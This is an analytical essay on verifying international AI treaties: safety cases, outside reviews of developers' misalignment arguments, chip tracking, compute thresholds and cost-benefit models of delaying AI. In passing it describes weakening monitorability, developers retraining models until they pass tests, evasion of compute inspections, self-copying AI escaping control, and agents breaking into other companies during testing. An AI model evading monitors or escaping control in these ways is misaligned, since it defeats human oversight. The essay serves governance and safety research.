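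Phrases like "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" are hard to compare with a legal limit. If they mean 2% and 60%, for example, the chance of an undetected fault without adequate protection is 0.8%, which is 80 times the limit of one in 10,000 that nuclear regulators typically set for severe core damage in a year. The comparison is loose, since an unprotected fault needn't lead to catastrophe, but an argument can sound reassuring and still fall far short of the standard that other dangerous industries meet.

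In October, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged that the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence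 suggested.

A treaty inspector in the reviewers' position could have approved those models, but should have refused to let the approval cover the next ones, because a permission that depends on a model's limited ability has to expire when ability grows. The inspector would also need the right to publish without the developer's consent and access to the raw records, since examples missing from the public report changed the reviewers' view.

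METR had much wider access for a second review, which covered the risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outside reviewer can therefore accept a developer's conclusion about overall risk and still dispute whether a rule applied. Treaty inspectors should assess overall risk separately from whether a rule applied, because otherwise a finding of low risk will tend to excuse a breach of the rule.

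Anthropic's risk ratings have also risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company's rating was "low". For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described only what had changed since its last argument. It accepted that several claims had become weaker but thought the conclusion still held. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, but worries that a series of small allowances could keep an argument in use after it has stopped being sound. A treaty could require developers to write a complete safety case from scratch every year.

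Monitoring deserves particular attention in each new safety case because many rely on it to catch what tests miss. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A safety case that relies on monitoring might therefore become invalid within months.

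Safety cases can also become a formality. The Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. Inspectors could guard against this by paying a separate team to argue that the model is dangerous.

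### Mathematical proof

A proof would avoid the problems of sampling and suspicion because it covers every case its assumptions allow. Both Aguirre's scheme and the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues describe would rely on such proofs.

Engineers have proved useful properties of small systems. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of code and the proof about 200,000. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that were designed to help aircraft avoid collisions.

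The size of a frontier model makes it hard to prove safe, but deciding what to prove is probably harder. AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check, so the labour matters much less than it did. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, lists three things a guarantee needs: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a way to verify that the AI system meets that specification. To prove that a model never helps anyone make a biological weapon, someone would have to define mathematically which sentences would help which people. A valid proof based on a poor definition would give very little protection.

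Inspectors could ask for proofs about the software around the model instead. Developers can specify exactly what a sandbox must block or when a data centre must release an encryption key. Such proofs would rule out some failures, but they wouldn't establish that the model is safe or cover faulty hardware or a bribed employee.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In 2026 OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. So behaviour tests, despite their weaknesses, can produce a failure clear enough to stop a commercially important release. But they did so only at the last stage, when the model already existed. Cancelling a release doesn't delete the weights or settle what employees may do with them, and an inspector would want a separate decision on each. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result itself, so the case is little evidence of how it would have treated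 a narrower failure.

The decision is harder when the developer returns with a new version. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of passing a set of tests by luck. If the developer retrains it after each failure and tries again, the chance of passing within five independent attempts is 67%. The chance is higher if the developer trains directly against the failed tests. Inspectors should therefore count every attempt, keep some tests secret, and ask the developer to explain what caused the failure. A treaty body would have had to ask these questions about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI has since released.

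In November OpenAI described its own safety cases. The company also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI. These checks cover much the same stages as staged permission, except that OpenAI reviews itself. Inspectors could test one part of this system in an afternoon by giving a developer an unannounced order to halt a model and timing the response. A licence could require this drill every month, although a quick halt protects people only from faults that somebody has noticed.

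## Whether permitted work can be told from forbidden work

A treaty body can test or halt only the models it knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two jobs, checking that declared work follows the rules and checking that nobody is doing large-scale work without declaring it. To do this, inspectors have to find the chips and establish whether the chips are training a model or only running one. If a treaty allows some large runs, inspectors must also compare each run with its approved plan and notice if a specialised model is becoming a general one.

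### Where the chips are

Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. Each government would register the location, type, number and serial numbers of its chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and need the technical body's approval to move any chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could report working chips as broken and keep using them. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

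New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories make them, and the draft treaty would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

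Even a small share of missing chips matters, because the danger depends on their absolute number. Researchers had counted roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the G7 and China by October 2025. If 1% of these ended up in one hidden site, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. The total is also growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter increases 2.5-fold a year.

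If one country suspects another of hiding a site, it can ask for a challenge inspection, which requires the suspected country to open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues model this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council votes to stop it. Their draft instead requires its own Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side would still not know what was in the building.

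### Whether the chips are training or only running

Most draft treaties let people keep running existing models, so many chips would stay switched on. Inspectors could prevent large-scale training on these chips, without new technology, by requiring slow cables between them. The chips could still run models for users because, with the methods of 2025, chips running a model exchange far less data than chips training one together.

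This method is becoming less reliable. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that frontier companies keep publishing better ways to train a model across separate sites with little communication between them. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training a model and running it, because much of its computation goes into running the model to produce attempts at a task.

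Inspectors could also measure electricity use. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Users' requests arrive much less regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether an external meter could detect training when the operator tries to hide it. It uses simulated power data because real data wasn't available, and it assumes that one large job dominates the building. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current in a real Nvidia H200 chip, but those conditions are very different from a data centre with 100,000 chips and an owner who wants to deceive the inspectors.

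### Whether a run matches its approved plan

Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could check a declared run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves the model at regular intervals. Inspectors then pick some intervals at random and redo the computation on chips that both sides trust. If the results don't match, the developer ran something else. If a developer has falsified 1% of the intervals, the chance that 300 random checks miss all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

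If the run has 100,000 intervals, those checks repeat only 0.3% of the work. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, that is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about five weeks on 1,000 trusted H100s. That amount of computing is tolerable, but Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the things engineers still have to build. Researchers also need ways to spot code or data that a developer has designed to pass the checks while doing something else.

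Repeating parts of a run tests only the work that the developer declares. To find hidden work in the same building, inspectors would compare the declared work with the total estimated from power meter readings. If that comparison is accurate to within 2%, a developer with 100,000 H100s in a data centre could hide the work of 2,000 of them, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. In the largest known data centre, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 2% of the chips could reach the same total in about nine hours.

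These checks could show that a protein model was trained on the approved protein data, but not what else it had learned to do. Inspectors would still have to test its checkpoints for unrelated abilities and compare the scores with limits in the permit, and someone would have to choose those limits. Baker and colleagues note that confirming a score is below a limit doesn't show that the limit is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that countries would ideally approve development on the basis of a safety case, but uses compute thresholds instead because people understand AI safety so poorly. If a treaty allowed exceptions to those thresholds, countries would still have to judge whether the excepted work was safe.

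### Which methods are ready

Inspectors also have to protect secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal system, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, as one that proves one side's compliance to the other while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. This is difficult because a device that records the traffic between chips might also record the model weights. The host would worry that the device was spying, and the inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with it, so both would need to examine it before use.

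| Method | What it could reveal or prevent | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Where declared chips are | Usable now |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Whether chips have moved or are switched off | Usable now |
| Slow cables | Large-scale training on chips meant for running models | Usable now, but becoming less reliable |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Hidden sites, false declarations and secret research | Usable now, with uncertain results |
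| Power meters and network taps | Whether chips are training, and how much work they do | Early research |
| Repeating parts of a run | Whether the run matches its plan | Needs trusted clusters and tests against cheating |
| Security features inside chips | What the chips have run | Basic versions exist; in 2025 Scher and colleagues expected robust ones to take two to five years |

The IAEA already uses several of the simpler methods. It has over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what AI inspectors could learn from each of the agency's methods. Although a seal can show that uranium is still in its container, it can't show that nobody copied a model before the computer was sealed.

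Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that the two countries could verify rules on AI development. The company builds monitoring hardware, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but they think cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. If governments signed a treaty now, they would have to rely heavily on people at the sites. Scher and colleagues would switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

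### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Even if inspectors caught every training run above a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, AI capability would still rise, because training methods improve. Suppose these improvements cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve what took 10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ FLOP at the start. It matches an original run of 10²⁵ FLOP when *r*ᵗ = 10, so *t* = 1 / log₁₀ *r*. If *r* is 3, this takes about 2.1 years. Matching an original run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes twice as long, about 4.2 years.

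To hold capability constant, the treaty body would have to divide the threshold by *r* every year.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁵ | Of 10²⁶ | Of 10²⁷ | Threshold needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 10²² |
| 50-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4 × 10²⁰ |

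The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 language models. It found that the computation needed fell by half about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Its data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16- to 60-fold fall per year among models from 2023 to 2025. It forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but cautioned that the guess might change from day to day. Researchers have few models to compare and often don't know how much computation went into them.

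At the tenfold rate, the threshold would fall in two years to 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The maximum size of an unmonitored cluster would also have to shrink, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years at the threefold rate, or 14 months at the tenfold rate.

A cap might itself slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 may have come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI reports that in the study's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent progress would have been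 much smaller without growth in computation.

That study had to extrapolate to 10²³ FLOP from experiments no larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI also thinks better training data explains much of the recent progress, and a cap on computation wouldn't stop developers from improving their data. Negotiators could reasonably hope that a cap would slow progress, but they shouldn't assume it would stop progress entirely.

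### Why some drafts restrict research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no good alternative. If methods kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. A single discovery could undermine the treaty with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the rate of threefold a year.

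Their draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general models
- ways to train models outside monitored sites
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would sort this research into work they monitor and work they ban. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research. Researchers could still freely develop AI for specific uses such as drug discovery.

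The objection that this would harm science is strong. A method that improves a general model may also improve a model of proteins. If better data drives much of the progress, officials would have to restrict work on selecting and cleaning data, which nearly every AI developer does. They might also block safety research, since a new way to make models easier to control is often a new training method. Restrictions on chip design would delay chips that use less electricity.

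Policing the restrictions might initially be easier than it sounds. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Interviewing all 5,000 four times a year would take about 80 interviews per working day. Inspectors could also track where former AI researchers work, and governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But a small group with ordinary computers might escape notice, especially if it was developing a new kind of AI that needed few chips.

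Governments have struggled to contain software before. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition until 1996, but Phil Zimmermann's program PGP, released in 1991, spread around the world anyway. Nuclear secrets have leaked too, but a country that steals a bomb design still needs uranium, just as someone who learns a better training method still needs chips. Restrictions on research could therefore give inspectors more time, but they couldn't replace controls on chips.

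### When AI systems do the research

Interviews are no use if the researcher is an AI system, and developers now rely on AI for far more of their research than when Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. One sign, reported in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, is that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added code that required very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

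Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so such a model could just about fit on an unmonitored cluster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better methods make running a model of a given ability about three times as efficient each year, so researchers could get more work from the same chips over time.

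*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, it can do so only if AI systems take over more kinds of research task quickly enough, because otherwise the tasks left to people limit the pace. Each chip must also do more research, or the fixed supply of chips will not be enough.

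Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research that must be above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty about both. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. This uncertainty makes it hard both to set a threshold and to know whether a limit on chips would work at all.

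The model leaves out the computation that researchers need for training and experiments. A treaty would limit that computation, so the model may overstate the danger under a treaty. In a July 2026 report, Epoch AI adds that millions of automated researchers might struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. These are reasons for hope, but inspectors would still need to check what AI models are doing, either by detecting forbidden research or by confirming that chips were running only approved models. Detecting forbidden research would be especially intrusive, because the same chips handle users' private conversations.

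### How governments could lose control

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI. They fall into four groups: failure to track or monitor chips, thresholds that no longer work, the creation of catastrophically dangerous models, and political obstacles. Governments could reverse some of them, such as a state's refusal to accept inspections. Barnett considers five almost impossible to reverse:

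- continued improvement in training methods
- a new way of building AI that needs much less computation
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release or theft of such a model
- the release of an AI system that can survive and copy itself without human help

A model counts as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a directly harmful successor. Deleting such a model might not be enough, because developers make many copies during ordinary training and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that all of them are gone. Governments would then have to monitor even small clusters that could run the model. This is a serious problem for safety research above the threshold, because one authorised run could produce a model that requires this monitoring indefinitely.

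Barnett doesn't predict when governments will lose the ability to restrain AI. They might not realise it until it has happened, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or exactly when a model could set off dangerous progress by itself.

The figures for algorithmic progress give a rough idea of how soon someone could train a dangerous model on unmonitored chips. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP today were dangerous. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could start training its equivalent in 6.3 years at the threefold rate, or in three years at the tenfold rate, and the training would take two years. If the danger comes from running existing models, it may already be too late. Barnett would let people run these models without monitoring on the grounds that they aren't catastrophically dangerous, but METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research makes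 that harder to assume about the newest ones.

Barnett recommends that governments start with measures that preserve their options. They could require new chips to report their location securely, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Inspectors would need much of this information under any of the proposed treaties, whether or not the treaty allowed exceptions.

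### How exceptions affect inspection

A flat ban gives inspectors a simple rule, because any training run above the threshold is a violation. If the treaty allows exceptions, some sites keep the fast cables and staff needed for large runs. Inspectors there must compare each run with its permit, and any error in their measurements could hide another run.

Legal activity can also hide illegal activity. In 2008, parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species allowed four African countries to sell stockpiled ivory. Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar later estimated that illegal ivory production rose by about two-thirds, perhaps partly because smugglers could pass off their ivory as legal. Other researchers dispute the estimate. The danger seems greater for AI, because very different training runs can look similar from outside.

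On the other hand, exceptions give developers a reason to declare their work. A company that can get a permit has less to gain from a secret project and could lose the permit if someone exposed one. Inspectors would also learn from lawful runs. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better ways to predict how much power a given job should use, and records from monitored runs would help.

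This incentive would probably work best on companies that want to sell their models. It would do little to deter a government that wanted a secret military model, because it wouldn't expect to get a permit. Exceptions might therefore reduce the number of secret projects while leaving the most dangerous ones.

The effect also depends on where permitted runs take place. Negotiators could confine them to a few sites with resident inspectors and require slow cables everywhere else. This would keep most of the simplicity of a flat ban for inspectors, as a joint project would. Licensed companies could rent time at shared sites, as many already do with cloud providers, though they would have to trust the site operators with their secrets. The treaty would be hardest to enforce if it let companies do permitted runs in dozens of their own data centres.

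## What restriction costs and how to weigh it against risk

Exceptions make a treaty harder to enforce, so negotiators need to know what they would gain by allowing them. A ban on large training runs would leave people with two of the three main sources of AI's benefits. They could keep using existing models and building specialised systems, most of which need much less computation than the proposed thresholds. They would lose, or get later, the benefits that only new and larger general models can provide.

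### Where recent benefits came from

Two of the best-documented recent benefits came from specialised systems. Google DeepMind's hurricane model forecasts storms three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, AFP reported in November 2026. DeepMind trained an earlier weather model, GraphCast, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips, using at most about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A successor could use forty times as much and stay below 10²⁴ FLOP. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January that, in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it.

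The year's mathematical proofs came from general models. Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, in 88 hours. In a December analysis, the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

General models have also done research in biology, with less certain results. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team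 had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but his account suggests that scientists might soon have announced the system without a frontier model's help.

| Source of benefit | Examples | Under a ban on new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Existing general models | More proofs and database searches with today's models | Continues |
| Specialised systems | Hurricane forecasts, breast screening | Mostly continues, with inspections of larger runs |
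| New general models | Whatever today's models can't do | Stops or comes later |

The mathematical proofs show how much the date of a treaty matters. If governments had adopted Scher and colleagues' draft when it appeared in November 2025, developers could not have trained the models that found most of those proofs. A treaty adopted now would let mathematicians keep using those models for years. Delaying new models by a year can therefore hold back a lot of progress, at least in mathematics, but nobody can tell from past results what the next year's models would add.

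This sorting is little help in deciding exactly where to set a threshold. Developers publish few training figures, so outsiders can't tell whether a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could have found the same proofs as one trained with 10²⁷. The categories also overlap, because engineers use general models to write code for specialised ones. Famous results are also a poor sample of the benefits, since most people use AI for ordinary work.

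Better training methods would gradually weaken a compute cap's protection, but they would also reduce the benefits lost to the cap by letting developers build more useful models below it.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. His first model uses four quantities:

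- *g* is the yearly growth in consumption while the AI runs, which he sets at 10%.
- δ is the yearly chance that the AI causes extinction.
- *c* is consumption per person.
- *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

In the US, the value of a year of life is estimated at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6 today. The expected loss from running the AI for another year is δ × *v*(*c*) and the gain is *g*, so running it is worthwhile as long as *v*(*c*) is below *g*/δ. If δ is 1%, that ratio is 10, and people should run the AI until they are rich enough for *v* to rise from 6 to 10. If δ is 2%, the ratio is 5, and they should never start. Jones made up both values of δ to show how much the answer depends on it.

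The answer also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. People should then run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a 33% risk of extinction. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling however rich people become. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a 4% risk.

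Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble. Under it, people should accept any extinction risk below 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁, where *U*₀ is total wellbeing without the AI and *U*₁ is total wellbeing with it. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in three cases.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite at once | 10% growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
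| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same kind of loss. How much risk a treaty should allow therefore depends heavily on the source of medical progress. If existing models and specialised systems could halve the death rate, new general models would mainly add wealth, and the acceptable risk would fall to a few percent.

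The main limitation is that Jones compares using the AI now with never using it, which leaves out the possibility that safety research could lower the risk while people wait. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds pauses to the model. The original code missed some cases where a pause was the best choice, and a correction in August 2025 added them.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that American agencies typically place on a life. At that value, removing a one-percentage-point risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about 14 months of American GDP per person. A treaty that cut extinction risk by one percentage point could therefore cost nearly 12% of GDP a year for ten years and still be worthwhile, even without counting the benefit to future generations.

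Jones's full model gives a higher figure, but the simpler calculation is a better guide. In his baseline case, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That would cost about $134,000 per person, for a reduction worth about $33,000 at the value he puts on a life.

### Whether faster growth can be safer

Slowing down can also be dangerous if the world already faces a risk of catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calculates total risk by multiplying the yearly chance of catastrophe at each level of technology by the years spent at that level, then adding the results. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage with a 0.1% risk each year. The chance of catastrophe during that stage is 9.5% if it lasts 100 years and 4.9% if it lasts 50. If the world stayed at that stage forever, a catastrophe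 would eventually happen.

Growth can also reduce risk by making people willing to pay more for safety. In one simulation, a ten-year leap forward in technology raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65%. This assumes that γ is above 1 and that governments choose safety policies well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that governments may not do so.

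The result can reverse if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use ζ (zeta) to measure how strongly yearly risk depends on the speed of development. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time, so total risk stays the same. If ζ is above 1, faster development raises total risk. With ζ at 1.5 and no change in safety policy, halving the speed would reduce total risk, as they measure it, by about 29%.

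They don't estimate ζ for AI. Amodei's case for a waiting period implies that ζ is above 1, because inspectors and safety researchers can't keep up with fast development. That seems likely while AI systems are helping to build their successors, but nobody has measured it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result also concerns faster progress in every field at once. A compute treaty would slow general AI while other work, such as vaccine research, continued, so their result counts against the treaty only if advanced AI would reduce other dangers. The result is a better argument against a permanent ban. In a 2025 revision, they conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

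### A break-even calculation

Suppose developers could go ahead now with a chance *p*₀ of catastrophe, or wait *T* years and reduce it to *p*₁. Each year of waiting loses a share *L* of the value that people could otherwise expect from the future, and a catastrophe loses all of it. Waiting is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *L*)ᵀ > 1 − *p*₀.

If waiting cuts the risk from 10% to 5% and each year of waiting loses 1% of the value, a delay breaks even at 5.4 years. A ten-year delay would have to cut the risk to about 0.5% to break even. At this rate of loss, each percentage point of risk removed is worth about a year of waiting.

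The 1% figure is roughly right for people alive today if advanced AI would end most deaths from disease and ageing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. Future generations lose much less from a delay, since most of them would be born after advanced AI arrived anyway. The table starts from a 10% risk and shows how the break-even point changes depending on whose interests count.

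| Whose interests count | Value lost per year | Break-even if delay cuts the risk to 5% | If it cuts the risk to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with a 10% chance of dying each year | 10% | 6 months | 11 months |
| Everyone alive, with double the yearly loss to reflect priority for the ill | 2% | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| Everyone alive, equally | 1% | 5.4 years | 9.5 years |
| Future generations have 90% of the weight | 0.1% | 54 years | 95 years |
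| Future generations have 99% of the weight | 0.01% | About 540 years | About 950 years |

The patient's row assumes that new AI would bring a cure and that the cure is nearly all the patient hopes for. If existing or specialised AI could provide half that benefit, the patient would lose half as much from each year of delay and could accept a delay roughly twice as long.

The very long delays in the last row also depend on the world being safe in the meantime. If other dangers carried a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe that advanced AI would remove, the break-even point would fall from 540 years to about 49. People who care mostly about future generations can therefore support a long but finite delay.

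Jones's model seems to contradict this, because giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption, a halved death rate and γ at 2, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. But that result again comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If AI came twenty years later instead, most future generations would still live longer.

### What a supervised route would have to deliver

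A treaty that allows supervised development above its threshold has to be better than both open competition and a halt without exceptions. Suppose open competition carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, while a ten-year halt would reduce that risk to 2% but lose 1% of the future's value each year. Allowing supervised development could avoid some of that loss but might add risk.

| Policy | Total risk | Value lost per year | Expected value kept |
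|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | 10% | None | 90.0% |
| Halt without exceptions | 2% | 1% | 88.6% |
| Route that supplies half the lost benefit and adds no risk | 2% | 0.5% | 93.2% |
| The same, but adds 3 percentage points of risk | 5% | 0.5% | 90.4% |
| The same, but adds 6 percentage points of risk | 8% | 0.5% | 87.5% |
| Route that supplies a tenth of the lost benefit and adds no risk | 2% | 0.9% | 89.5% |

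In this example, the halt is slightly worse than competition. A route that supplies half the lost benefit makes the treaty better than competition only if it adds less than about 3.4 points of risk. A route that supplies a tenth isn't enough, even if it adds no risk. Exceptions for medical models would probably be similarly safe but limited, unless medicine accounts for most of the lost benefit. A joint project could supply much more, though the world would get less if the project kept the benefits from non-members.

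People who give future generations 90% of the weight should be much stricter about exceptions. For them, the same halt keeps 97% of the value, and a route that restores half the lost benefit justifies at most half a percentage point of extra risk. Two governments could therefore agree on how dangerous a training run is and still reasonably disagree about whether to permit it.

### The dispute over delay

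Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. That view doesn't require a formula, because extinction, unlike a delay, is irreversible. The calculations above also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones admits that many people disagree, and that their view could lead to more cautious limits.

Bostrom answers that people are dying now and that advanced AI might save them. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping their death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. Developing it would then raise their life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone. By this calculation, they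 should accept any risk below 97%.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also assumes that people value the thousandth extra year as much as the first, though he relaxes this later. He counts only existing people and leaves the interests of possible future generations for other work.

Surgery is also different because a patient can refuse it, while a developer that gambles with everyone's life doesn't have everyone's consent. Other people also can't rely on the developer's willingness to share the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept even higher risks.

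Bostrom concludes that developers should sometimes wait. When he assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and it gets longer if people discount the distant future. Delay is most useful when safety improves at a moderate or fairly slow pace. If safety improves very quickly, developers needn't wait long, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little unless the risk is so high that they should never launch.

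In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because he expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. This would favour a route that lets a careful developer build a powerful model long before anyone releases it. However, his model ties the risk of an AI catastrophe to deployment, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during testing. If a system could escape while researchers were studying it, reaching that stage quickly would be a mistake.

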